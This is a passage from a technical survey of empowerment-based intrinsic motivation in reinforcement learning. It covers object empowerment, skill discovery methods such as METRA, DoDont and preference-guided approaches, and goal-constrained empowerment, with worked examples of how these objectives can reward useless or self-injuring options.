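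Rasheed used this measure to compare two tools for moving a can on a ten-by-ten grid. A broom pushes the can one cell. A picker attaches to the can, which then moves with the agent and swings around it when the agent turns the tool. With the picker next to the can, the agent can put the can in eight places in one step, by moving in any of four directions or turning the tool to any of four directions, so the agent has 3 bits of object empowerment. With the broom, it has 1 bit.

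At this horizon, empowerment over the whole state is the same for both tools, even when the can is out of reach, because every new position of the tool counts as an outcome. At longer horizons, it can be higher for the broom. The broom can leave the can behind, so the positions of the tool and the can form more combinations than when they are stuck together. An agent that counted every outcome could therefore prefer the tool that gives it less control over the can.

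Rasheed then trained agents to put the can into a bin. Each agent's reward was the task reward plus a weighted bonus for object empowerment. With this bonus, agents learned the task in about 15,600 episodes using the picker and 37,700 using the broom, so the tool that gave more control over the can was also easier to learn with. Because these agents already had a goal, the experiments test whether object empowerment helps an agent learn a known task, which is easier than finding out which skills will matter when the task is unknown.

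In a second task, the agent started in a corridor with the can, and the picker lay outside. The agent could push the can to the bin in 18 steps, or fetch the picker first and finish in 15. Rasheed compared several bonuses over ten runs each.

| Bonus added to the task reward | Episodes needed to learn the best solution |
|---|---|
| Object empowerment | 11,494 ± 564 |
| Whole-state empowerment | 12,559 ± 1,406 |
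| Object empowerment and novelty | 13,514 ± 1,120 |
| Novelty | 17,692 ± 1,032 |
| None | 37,200 ± 3,400 |

The agent with object empowerment needed the fewest episodes to learn the task, but whole-state empowerment gave most of the same improvement over having no bonus. Choosing the can as the outcome saved a further 8% of the episodes, and the ranges of the two results overlap. The agent with the whole-state bonus picked up the tool and the can earlier in training than the agent with the object bonus. Rasheed suggests that it then learned the full task more slowly because the bonus drew it to places with high general control instead of to the bin.

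The horizon also matters here. With a one-step horizon, object empowerment is 1 bit next to the can and zero everywhere else, so it would draw the agent to the can without the picker. With a six-step horizon, it reaches 4.3 bits next to the picker and only 3.6 next to the can, because six steps are enough to pick up the tool and use it.

In *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extended the measure to worlds with several tools and objects. The designer names an object, and the agent works out which tool gives it the most control over that object, averaged over all states. For a tree, it chose an axe over a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key, none of which could affect the tree. For a boulder and a door together, it chose a wand that could destroy both over an axe that could destroy only the door. In both worlds, agents with the object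 empowerment bonus learned faster than agents with only the task reward. The paper doesn't compare object empowerment with other bonuses, so its results don't show that the choice of object caused the improvement.

In a third world, the task was to push a boulder onto a target, but the boulder was behind a locked door. Neither the key nor the axe can move the boulder, but at a horizon of at least seven steps, both raised the agent's control over it, because the agent could use them to open or destroy the door and then push the boulder. A designer may therefore need to name only the boulder, and can let the agent discover that the door matters too.

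Object empowerment still doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In front of the locked door, the key and the axe each give the agent 1 bit of control over the door, since it can clear the way or leave the door closed. Afterwards, an agent with the key can lock the door again and keeps its 1 bit, while an agent that has smashed the door has no control left over it. The measure can reflect the loss of later options, but it doesn't count the destruction itself as a loss. The axe likewise gives 1 bit of control over the tree whether someone wants the tree cut down or left alone. Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't account for an object's role in the task.

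### Twelve injuries that leave the inventory unchanged

In the earlier example, state A offered four useful outcomes, B offered the same four and twelve injuries, and C offered eight useful outcomes. An agent that maximised empowerment went to B. Now suppose that only the inventory counts, that each useful outcome leaves the agent with a different item, and that injuries don't change the inventory.

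| State | All outcomes count | Only the inventory counts | Only the inventory counts, and the agent can also do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| B | 4 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| C | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3.17 bits |

B's twelve injuries merge into one outcome, "inventory unchanged". B is left with five outcomes, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and the agent now goes to C. Adding more kinds of injury to B would make no difference.

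B still has slightly more empowerment than A (0.32 bits), although it adds only injuries. An unchanged inventory counts as a fifth outcome, and in B the agent can only produce it by hurting itself. An agent in B that practised all five outcomes equally often would still injure itself in one run out of five, down from twelve out of sixteen.

In the last column, the agent can do nothing in any of the states, which removes this advantage. A and B are now equal, and the agent no longer needs an injury to leave its inventory unchanged. But an agent that always does nothing when its goal is to keep its inventory has the same score as one that always breaks its arm instead. Leaving out health has made the agent indifferent to injury, whereas most designers would want it to avoid injury.

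Putting health back among the variables doesn't help, because the agent would then gain empowerment from every level of health it could reliably bring about, including low ones. Counting only increases, as in the study of people playing Crafter, would give an agent that maximised the measure a reason to get hurt and then recover, because full health can't increase.

The agent is indifferent only to harm, such as pain, that leaves its control over its inventory intact. With a long enough horizon, it would avoid breaking an arm if the injury stopped it from picking things up, just as the agent in Crafter learned to avoid death.

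An agent can still have useless options within the variables the designer chose. Suppose it has ten logs and can throw away as many as it likes. It can then end up with eleven different inventories, from zero to ten logs, which gives it 3.46 bits of empowerment, more than the 3 bits from C's eight useful items. To prevent this, the designer could count only whether the agent has any logs, but then the agent would have no reason to collect a second one unless its horizon were long enough to include making something that requires it.

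### What the designer has to get right

A designer who chooses the outcome variables gives up part of the universality that Klyubin and colleagues wanted from empowerment. Designers chose the inventory, the ball, the cubes, the can and the tree each for a different world, and none would make sense in most of the other worlds.

Choosing variables is still less work than writing a reward function, because the designer doesn't have to say where the ball should go, how much to reward a good position or how to weigh it against other things. The ant's 42 variables form only 861 pairs, so naming the right pair takes less than ten bits of information. That was enough to make the robot kick a ball instead of spreading out across its arena.

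The designer has to choose the right outcomes, however. If the designer leaves out a means, such as the door in front of the boulder, the agent can often still discover its importance through its effect on the outcomes that count. Leaving out an end is more serious. Suppose a robot's score depends only on its control over a can, and a vase stands in the way. The robot has no reason to go around the vase. If the vase counted too, being able to break it would add to the robot's empowerment, and the robot would have a reason to leave it intact because breaking it would use up that option.

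A designer can also count too few outcomes. In the world with the tree, an agent without the axe has zero eight-step control over the tree in every cell except the one where the axe lies. This measure therefore shows that the axe is worth having once the agent reaches it, but doesn't guide the agent there. Counting more outcomes would give more guidance, but would also draw the agent to things that nobody cares about.

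Finally, someone must divide the world into variables before a designer can choose among them. Rasheed acknowledges that object empowerment depends on objects and tools that the designer defines in advance, and the experiments rely on a known model of how the world responds to actions. SEE learns from experience instead, but someone must still specify which numbers describe the ball or the inventory. A simulator provides these numbers by name, but a robot's camera provides millions of pixel values, none of which is the position of the ball. The robot's designer would first need a system that finds the ball in the image, or a way for the robot to learn a useful description of the world by itself.

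## Can an agent learn which outcomes matter?

A robot whose only sensor is a camera has to learn which differences between images are worth counting. It can learn some of this from its own experience, since moving a leg and crossing a room affect its later options differently. It can also learn from people, who can show it what they want or judge what it has done.

### Strategies instead of plans

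Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv gave an early answer for game-playing programs that have no goal yet in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*. An agent that can move in four directions on a grid has 4⁶ = 4,096 six-step plans. They limited their agent to four of these plans because they suspected that animals find structure in their choices partly to save effort. The agent used the information bottleneck, a method that sorts plans into a fixed number of groups while preserving as much information as possible about where the plans lead. It then kept one plan from each group.

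At first, the groups were mostly arbitrary. Without noise, every cell is just another outcome, so the method had no reason to group a plan with one that ends in the next cell. Anthony and colleagues solved this by softening the horizon. The agent considers a plan of n steps and every way of spending m further steps, then averages over these continuations:

$$p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n) = \frac{1}{c^m}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n, a^m)$$

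Here aⁿ is the plan, aᵐ is a continuation and c is the number of actions available at each step. Two plans are now similar if the futures that follow them overlap. A group of similar plans is a strategy, and from each strategy the agent keeps the plan that should leave it with the most empowerment.

In a puzzle modelled on the game Sokoban, a box blocked a doorway. When the agent had four steps to plan, three further steps and room for two strategies, it pushed the box aside or into the doorway 95% of the time. With five further steps instead of three, it usually stood below the box without touching it. From there it could still reach 38 states, compared with 31 after clearing the door.

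The method also kept an agent alive in a game modelled on Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the agent. With an ordinary horizon, planning further ahead didn't help, because being caught counted as one more reachable outcome. With the softened horizon, the agent fled. But it also tended to keep a ghost directly behind it, since this made the ghost predictable. Anthony and colleagues note that this gave the agent a permanent option of killing itself in a controlled way.

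Grouping by future can even favour permanent harm. Suppose the four useful outcomes in state B all lead back to the same safe area, and so share a future, while each of the twelve injuries disables the agent in a different way. If all sixteen outcomes are equally likely and the agent has room for four strategies, the most informative grouping puts the useful outcomes together and divides the injuries into three groups of four, so three of the four strategies lead to injury. The method uses no knowledge of goals, except that someone has to choose the number of strategies.

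### Distance measured in time

In skill discovery, *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) tackled the problem of tiny movements by measuring the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. This distance depends on how the world works, not on how it is described, so it also suits camera images.

A network φ learns to place every state on a map with only a few dimensions, such as two for a simulated humanoid. One step can move the robot by at most one unit on this map. Each skill z is a direction, and the robot's reward for a step from s to s′ is how far it moves in that direction:

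$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z, \qquad \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \leq 1$$

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the distance between the first and last positions, measured along z. If z has length one, a skill that raises an arm in ten steps and then holds it still earns at most 10, while one that walks straight ahead for 200 steps can earn up to 200. Mutual information does not reflect this difference. Because the map has so few dimensions, the robot earns the most by using them for changes that take a long time, such as travelling.

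METRA was the only one of the 12 methods tested that learned, from images alone, varied ways to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the robots could infer their location from the images, although they describe METRA as using no prior knowledge. The colouring made location, which they also used to score the robots, easier to learn.

An outcome that takes a long time to reach isn't necessarily useful. If a robot needs 20 steps to move a grain of sand, two arrangements that differ in ten grains are 200 steps apart, as far apart as the two ends of a 200-step walk. Pressing a fire alarm matters more but might take only one step. When Park and colleagues gave METRA a fixed list of skills instead of continuous directions, it also learned backflips and motionless poses.

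METRA has another weakness in how it treats injuries. A robot might break its arm in one step and never be able to mend it. METRA's map must use the same distance in both directions, so it is limited by the shorter one, and the injury counts as at most one unit. This gives the robot little reason to practise quick injuries, but reaching a pit 100 steps away can earn as much reward as reaching a safe place equally far away. Park and colleagues suggest using a map whose distances can differ by direction. It could represent that a broken arm doesn't heal, but someone would still have to decide whether this makes breaking it better or worse.

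### Learning a representation by seeking control

In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) argue that mutual information can produce large sets of skills. In their view, earlier methods underestimated the variety of new skills because those methods judged them with a classifier trained on the old ones. Their own classifier also takes the settings of the skill policy as input. In a simple two-dimensional room, their agent learned about 2,980 distinguishable skills (11.5 bits), compared with about 60 for Gregor and colleagues' method.

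The same objective trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a compact code for the skills to use. If the encoder gave every position in the room the same code, the agent would have no information about where it was starting from. "Go right" and "go down" would end in overlapping areas, so the agent would have fewer distinguishable skills. Levy and colleagues prove that no encoder gives more empowerment on average than one that keeps everything needed to predict the next observation.

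They tested this by adding two random numbers to each observation of the room. With a learned encoder, the agent had 11.0 bits of distinguishable skills, while an agent using the raw observations had 6.6. When the agent saw a room through images, it had 8.2 bits with a learned encoder and 3.5 with a random one. The agent could later use the learned codes to reach given goals, but it failed with codes from a random encoder.

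This is useful for deciding what an agent should pay attention to while it acts, but it doesn't narrow the outcomes that count, because the score still measures control over the whole final observation. An agent can learn to ignore random numbers this way and still gain from every pose it can reach. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a compact code, since the raw observation already contains everything needed to predict the next one and no encoder can beat it.

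The method also needs a model of how the world responds to actions, though in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) the same researchers had replaced the full model with one that predicts only compact codes. The method doesn't use any knowledge of goals.

### Control over the agent's own knowledge

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, proposed that an agent should seek control over its knowledge instead of its surroundings. In the game Minecraft, a wooden fortress is useful only in the forest where it stands, while knowledge of building techniques is useful in a desert too. Their agent keeps a library Z of things it knows and can edit it, for instance by combining two entries. Representational empowerment is the capacity of the channel from edits ω to the library Z′ that results:

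$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max_{p(\omega)} I(Z'; \omega \mid Z)$$

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the formula with small programs that write melodies. A library with "up" and "down" has about six effectively different variants, or 2.59 bits. A library with the more general "move" and "repeat" has about 18, or 4.17 bits. A third library contains "repeat" and a neural network that can write almost anything, but 15 of the network's 20 settings have unpredictable results. They give this third library 3.64 bits and conclude that the second is better.

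However, the third library's score is too low because the calculation subtracts the average unpredictability of all the settings. Channel capacity lets the agent choose how often to use each edit. If the agent treats the 15 unpredictable settings as one, the network has six distinguishable results and "repeat" has three variants, which makes 18 combinations. The two libraries therefore tie at 4.17 bits.

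Useless options are also a problem when the control is inside the agent. An agent that can write ten meaningless yes-or-no notes in its memory has 10 bits of representational empowerment, as many bits of control as ten grains of sand would give it. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by considering a new program for the library only after it has helped with a task, so goals influence the library through the tasks the agent has already faced.

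In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into working agents. They measure an edit's effects by checking which goals the agent can achieve before and after it, so meaningless notes add nothing to the score. But capacity counts any controllable difference, so an edit that makes a goal unachievable raises the score as much as one that makes a goal achievable.

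Where Dai and colleagues can't list every possible edit, they use a practical score that counts only gains. For a candidate concept σ and the agent's current model M, it is

$$V(\sigma) = q \sum_{g} \left[\, p(g \mid M \cup \{\sigma\}) - p(g \mid M) \,\right] - \lambda c$$

where q is the estimated chance that the concept is valid, p is the rate at which the agent achieves a goal g, c is the cost of storing the concept, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The sum covers sample goals that the agent can't yet achieve but that the concept might unlock. If a concept with q = 0.9 raises success on two such goals from 0 to 80% and the storage penalty is 0.5, its score is 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.94, and the agent keeps it if its successes are reliable.

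In one set of simulations, agents had to discover causal rules and could measure their results on a coarse, medium or fine scale. Ordinary empowerment always favoured the fine scale, which has the most distinguishable values, even when it was noisy. Agents using representational empowerment chose the medium scale 63% of the time when it was the most reliable, and the fine scale 97% of the time when the fine scale was the most reliable. These agents scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering the rules in new tasks, compared with 0.38 for agents with a random scale. In a similar game, 70 people also chose the medium scale most often.

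Dai and colleagues then let a language model invent the concepts in two families of grid games. The agent kept general skills, such as going to an object to pick it up. It discarded a skill for picking up an object at one particular position, even though that skill worked reliably. On new levels, the agent succeeded 47% of the time in one family and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable concept. Dai and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since it covers only two families of games.

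This is the clearest sign so far that an agent can learn to ignore irrelevant abilities, but the sample goals determine which abilities count as relevant. One new level required the agent to put objects next to each other. All the goals that the language model had proposed in training involved a single object or the agent itself, so a "next to" concept could not score on any of them. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time on that level.

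### Differences that people would describe

A language model can also supply the distance between outcomes. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) keeps METRA's reward but replaces distance in time with distance in meaning. At each step, a language model describes the state in words, and a second model turns the description into numbers. Two states can be far apart on the robot's map only if their descriptions differ a lot. A robot will probably get nearly the same description with its arm at 9 cm as at 10 cm, so it gets little reward for alternating between the two positions.

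"The robot is holding a cup" and "the robot has broken its arm" have very different meanings. Distance in meaning makes an injury more noticeable, but not less desirable. Information about goals comes only from the designer's prompt and from which differences the model mentions.

In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) has the model judge states as well. The goals are a person's stated intentions. The model scores each state by how well it fits them, and these scores re-weight the skill-discovery reward. Earlier methods taught a simulated cheetah to roll in all directions. With the scores, the cheetah stopped flipping and rolling and kept out of hazardous areas.

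*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that describing every state becomes impractical for robots with many joints. In its approach, a designer writes the rules of a simple game in a few lines of code, and the agent learns skills by playing against itself. The rules determine which skills matter because they define what counts as success.

### Eight videos

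Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, used videos to show robots what people want. Their method, DoDont, trains a network on a few videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour. For any two consecutive states, the network estimates the probability p̂ that they come from a desirable video. The method multiplies METRA's reward by this estimate:

$$r = \hat{p}(s, s')\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

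One test used a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot, with four videos of successful running and four of random movements. METRA mostly taught the four-legged robot to roll. With DoDont, it ran upright instead of rolling, and its skills covered more ground because running took it further. Kim and colleagues measured the area covered and the reward for running, but not what share of the skills was still unwanted.

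METRA was less effective when a hand-written running reward replaced the network. It worked for the cheetah but did poorly with the four-legged robot. When two other methods used the network's score as an ordinary task reward, their robots learned to do little more than stand upright.

The choice of videos supplies the goals, and choosing four videos of running comes close to specifying a task. The undesirable videos in this test showed random movements, not injuries, so the network learned to recognise poor running rather than danger. Another weakness is that the multiplication cannot make a step worse than standing still, since even a rating of zero only reduces the step's reward to zero. A robot would therefore still gain by crossing a hazard if it could run a long way on the other side.

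### Choosing between two clips

A person who makes videos in advance can warn only against dangers they have thought of. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask for judgements during training instead, so that people can react to whatever the robot has discovered. A person sees two short clips and picks the better one. A network learns a score r̂ that explains these choices. If the total scores of two clips differ by 2, for instance, the model predicts that the person will choose the higher one 88% of the time. The robot then receives

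$$r = \alpha\,\hat{r}(s, a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

The weight α sets how much the preferences count relative to diversity. Suppose a path through a hazard earns 10 points for diversity and −2 for preference, while a path around it earns 7 and 0. With α = 1, the robot goes through the hazard, because 8 is more than 7. With α = 2, the path through the hazard scores only 6, so the robot goes around. A penalty can make a bad step worse than standing still only if someone sets α high enough. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training.

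They tested the method in a two-dimensional room with hazardous areas and in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Plots of the robot's paths in the room show that its skills avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well. Another method, which first maximises a task reward and then looks for variety, also followed the preferences but covered less of the room. In general, a higher α produces skills that people prefer but that vary less. Less variety isn't always a loss, but a measure of diversity can't distinguish removing state B's injuries from removing useful skills.

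In most of these experiments, a formula that already contained the right answer replaced the person, and the robot could usually ask it unlimited questions. People are slower and less consistent. They can also judge the robot only after it acts, and training starts with α = 0 because early behaviour is too incoherent to compare, so a physical robot might damage itself several times before a person could object.

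Newer methods are designed to get more information from each human judgement. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label a behaviour as running, walking or jumping instead of ranking it against another, and only when the program prompts them. *COLLIE* (2026) guides skill discovery with a small number of human labels and without further training. In both methods, the information about what people want comes from the labels.

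*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) presents a method that learns skills from many people's preferences and tries to preserve the criteria they share. People who want a robot for different jobs may still agree that it shouldn't damage itself. The robot could learn to avoid damaging itself before it knew which job it would get.

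## What changes when a known goal constrains empowerment?

Human preferences give an agent a rough idea of which skills to learn. A complete reward function is more precise, because the agent can use it to work out how much reward to expect from each action. The agent can then calculate how much control it can keep while still doing its task well.

*Goal-Directed Empowerment* (Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2020) defines goal-directed empowerment as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its future states while the agent still earns enough reward on average.

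### A minimum average value

The measure relies on the action-value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. The action-value of a sequence of n actions is the reward the agent expects to collect during those n steps, plus the most it can expect to collect afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \dots + R_n + V^{*}(S') \mid s, a\right]$$

Here a is the whole sequence of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and V* is the expected reward of an agent that behaves optimally from there. Suppose the goal is six steps away and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every time step. Taking two steps towards the goal has a value of −6, waiting for two time steps has a value of −8, and taking two steps away from the goal has a value of −10.

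Goal-directed empowerment is then the usual maximum with one added condition:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\theta}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a) \geq \theta_s$$

The threshold θ applies to the average over all the sequences, not to each one separately. With a threshold of −8, an agent could take two steps towards the goal half the time and two steps away from it the other half.

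Each state needs its own threshold, because a threshold of −8 is impossible to meet when the goal is 20 steps away and very lenient when it is two steps away.

### Adding reward to the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The calculation changes the ordinary Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in one place. It goes as follows.

1. Work out the action-value of every sequence. This requires solving the task first, at least on paper.
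2. Choose a number μ, which is zero or more.
3. Run the ordinary algorithm, which multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), where d(a) measures how far its outcomes depart from the average. At every update, also multiply the probability by e to the power μQ(s,a) before rescaling.
4. If the average action-value is below the threshold, try again with a higher μ.

The multiplier μ sets how much a point of reward is weighted relative to a unit of information. When μ is zero, the extra factor disappears and the result is ordinary empowerment. As μ grows, probability shifts towards higher-value sequences until only the best are left. If the threshold is higher than the value of the best sequence, no μ can satisfy it, so the problem has no solution.

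When the threshold is binding, raising it slightly reduces the maximum empowerment by μ nats, or about 1.44μ bits, per additional point of average reward.

### States A, B and C with a threshold

In the earlier example, state A offers four useful outcomes, B offers the same four plus twelve injuries, and C offers eight useful outcomes. Suppose any useful outcome is worth one point and any injury is worth nothing. An ordinary reward maximiser values the three states equally, because it can earn a point in each. The table gives the goal-directed empowerment for several thresholds.

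| Minimum average value | A | B | C | Share of injuries in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2 bits | 3.04 bits | 3 bits | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2 bits | 2.63 bits | 3 bits | 10% |
| 1.0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0% |

A value of 0.8 for B requires μ to be about 2.48, which makes e^μ equal to 12. All sixteen outcomes start with the same probability and d, so only their values affect their relative weights. Each useful outcome ends up with twelve times the weight of an injury. The four useful outcomes have a combined weight of 48 and the twelve injuries have a combined weight of 12, so the useful outcomes get 80% of the probability.

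At thresholds of 0.9 and 1.0, an agent that seeks goal-directed empowerment goes to C, which is an improvement on ordinary empowerment. At 0.8, it goes back to B. The switch happens at about 0.81, where the agent is allowed to choose injuries 19% of the time. It chooses them as often as the threshold allows, because rare and distinctive outcomes carry a lot of information.

Setting the threshold at 0.9 isn't a reliable solution either. If B had 160 kinds of injury instead of twelve, it would beat C at that threshold too. At 0.99, B would need about 2⁹⁴ worthless outcomes, but an agent would have that many if it could waste its turn arranging 94 grains of sand, each in either of two places.

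A designer can also give injuries a lower score. If each is worth −10 instead of zero, a threshold of 0.8 allows injuries in only 1.8% of B's choices, and B's empowerment falls to 2.16 bits. But the designer then has to decide how bad an injury is, and empowerment was meant to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

### A limit on every action

A stricter rule would require every action the agent counts to reach the threshold by itself, so good actions could no longer make up for bad ones. In the example, any threshold above zero removes all twelve injuries, which leaves 2 bits in A and B and 3 bits in C. B would stay at 2 bits even if more injuries were added to it.

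This rule is harder to use when actions can fail. If every useful action carries a 1% risk of injury, none has a value above 0.99, so a threshold of 1.0 rules them all out. A threshold of 0.8 allows them, but also allows an action that injures the agent one time in five. The rule stops an agent from counting deliberate injuries as options, but doesn't protect it from accidents.

Both rules also share a more basic limitation, because they exclude only options that reduce reward, and many useless options don't. Suppose the agent can arrange ten grains of sand on its way to a useful outcome without losing any time. All 1,024 arrangements have full value, so they add 10 bits of goal-directed empowerment even at a threshold of 1.0. A scratch that the reward function doesn't penalise would also count. A known goal therefore rules out harms that it penalises, but not options that are irrelevant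 to it. To exclude those, a designer would still have to restrict the outcome variables.

### From a score to a policy

An agent that seeks states with high goal-directed empowerment may not complete its task, because the measure counts the options that are good enough but doesn't include how far they exceed that threshold. It could wait forever in a place with many acceptable routes to the goal.

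Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore defined a separate policy. For each action, the agent scores every state the action might lead to. The score is the sum of the information available there, μ times the average action-value, and the immediate reward for getting there. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score.

This policy does better in the example than the measure alone. A state's score is the logarithm of the total weight of its outcomes. With μ at 2.48, that total is 60 in B (four outcomes with weight 12 and twelve with weight 1) and 96 in C (eight with weight 12), so the agent goes to C. It would prefer B only if μ were below about 1.1, which would mean accepting an injury in at least half of its choices in B.

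The policy is also a compromise because it is based on action-values that don't describe what the agent does under that policy. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to make the values and the policy consistent by updating each in turn, but the result oscillated. They settled for a single pass that uses the optimal action-values throughout.

### What a goal costs in a grid world

Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested their approach in simulated grids with walls. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. In most of the experiments, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise took the agent sideways. The agent lost one point for every step until it reached the goal. They used the same μ in every cell, which fixes the rate at which reward trades off against information and lets the threshold vary from cell to cell.

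On a nine-by-nine grid with a horizon of two steps, empowerment without a goal averaged 1.93 bits. With μ at 128, the agent took the shortest route, and its goal-directed empowerment fell to almost zero in nearly every cell. Four cells kept about 0.4 bits because several action sequences from them were about equally good. At an intermediate μ of 0.25, the agent always reached the goal but went through well-connected cells where it could.

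Giving up all this empowerment gained the agent an average of 1.78 points, or slightly less than two steps. That small difference covers only one short detour, because the action-value assumes that the agent behaves optimally after its two steps. It leaves out the points lost to further detours, and an agent that always put empowerment first might never reach its goal.

In a larger maze, the goal reduced the agent's control most along the straight routes to it. Goal-directed empowerment was lower there than in the open areas beside those routes, where several different action sequences were about equally good. The loss grew as the agent approached the goal, because fewer good routes remained and it had to be more precise. Goal-directed empowerment was also lower in cells next to a wall, as ordinary empowerment is, because the wall limits movement. This drop was larger on the side away from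 the goal, where the agent was also unlikely to move away from the goal.

In another grid, the shortest route went through a narrow tunnel, and the goal lay near the edge, where movement was restricted. The horizon was four steps. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped in front of the tunnel, because going in would have reduced its options and going round would have reduced its reward. At 0.04, it took one step into the tunnel and stopped again. It reached the goal from every cell only at a higher setting, such as 0.17.

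Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret this as the caution of an agent that hasn't fully committed to its goal and expects that the goal might change. But if a delivery robot stopped halfway, an engineer might consider that a failure. The user also has to find a suitable μ by trial and error, and the values that worked ranged from 0.03 to more than 10 across the experiments.

#### Changing goals and late decisions

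Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested whether this caution helps by moving the goal while the agent was on its way. An optimal agent took the short route through a tunnel, while an agent guided by goal-directed empowerment took a longer route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell, and each agent headed for it with a new policy of the same kind as before. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations and counted the reward from the moment the goal moved.

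The agent that had kept its options open did no worse than the optimal one, and perhaps slightly better. This result is modest, and the test favoured empowerment because the goal moved in every trial. When a goal stays where it is, the longer route just takes more steps. Suppose the detour adds four steps if the goal stays and saves half a step if it moves. It is then worth taking only if the chance of a move is above 89%.

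In the last experiment, the agent could choose between two goals. The route to one crossed cells with an additional penalty of half a point, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent slipped 20% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. With μ at 10.2, the agent took the slippery route, as an optimal agent would, but with μ at 6.7, it took the penalized route to avoid losing control.

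In both cases, the agent first walked up a central corridor from which it could still reach either goal, and chose between them as late as possible. Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this delayed commitment. But the agent with the higher μ behaved like an optimal agent, so walking up the corridor probably reduced its reward little or not at all, and a reward maximiser might have done the same.

### Adding empowerment to the reward

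Several researchers had already combined empowerment with a task by adding empowerment to the task's reward. In 2017, Gabriel and colleagues did this with a method called empowered skills, which trains a robot on a weighted sum of the two. They approximated empowerment by the variety of outcomes alone. This is exact in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one it also rewards the robot for outcomes it can't control. According to Catenacci Volpi and Polani, the method produced diverse behaviour that helped against an opponent in table tennis.

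In 2019, Leibfried and colleagues put the sum on a firmer mathematical footing. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second is large when seeing the next state makes the agent's action much easier to guess, and its average is the mutual information between the action and the next state. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. The best policy and the best way of guessing depend on each other, but Leibfried and colleagues proved that every state has a unique optimal value and that an iterative calculation converges to it.

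They also tried a second version, which trains a separate policy to maximise empowerment and then gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where that policy has a lot of control. The two versions treat state B differently. In the first, the agent earns information only through its own actions, so it must sometimes injure itself to benefit from B's additional outcomes. If information is measured in nats, this agent prefers B only when α is less than about 1.1 times β, the same condition as for the goal-directed policy. In the second, the agent gets the bonus just for being in B and can still choose a useful outcome there, so it prefers B for any positive β.

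A two-room grid showed how reward and empowerment can conflict. When only empowerment counted, the middle of each room and the door between the rooms had high values, but the goal had a low value because reaching it ended the episode.

Results on the simulated robots mentioned earlier were mixed for the same reason. The first version learned faster at the start on Ant, the four-legged robot. The second improved a strong standard method, soft actor-critic, on a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither version beat soft actor-critic consistently. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment, in which case the bonus pulls the agent away from those states. They recommend that later work look for ways to change the weights during training.

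### Bonuses that don't hold the agent back

An agent with a bonus for empowerment can do better by not finishing its task. Suppose it is one step from a goal that is worth one point and ends the episode, and its current cell has 2.32 bits of empowerment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 points by waiting a step. If the bonus is more than about 0.004 points per bit, it gains more than it loses by waiting, and the same will be true at the next step.

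*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bonus that avoids this. The method first estimates potential empowerment from recorded experience alone. It then labels every step of a run with the highest empowerment that the agent reached at any point in that run. A network learns to predict this label, and the agent's bonus is proportional to the prediction. The agent still gains from visiting a highly empowered state without losing anything when it leaves. The weight of the bonus shrinks to zero by the middle of training, after which the agent learns only from its goal.

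When a simulated ant played with a ball, its measured empowerment rose as it approached the ball and dropped sharply when it kicked the ball away. A gripper's empowerment fell while it carried a block through the air, because it had to stay closed to keep control of the block. A plain empowerment bonus would therefore have discouraged the ant from kicking and the gripper from carrying, even though both actions are useful for their tasks.

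Garg and colleagues tested the bonus on tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it reaches a given goal. The bonus sped up learning on five combinations of task and dataset, three in mazes and two with a block, and made little difference on the rest. It didn't clearly help the ant get the ball to its target, even though the estimator had correctly estimated high empowerment around the ball. Adding the bonus to two existing exploration methods also improved them on some tasks.

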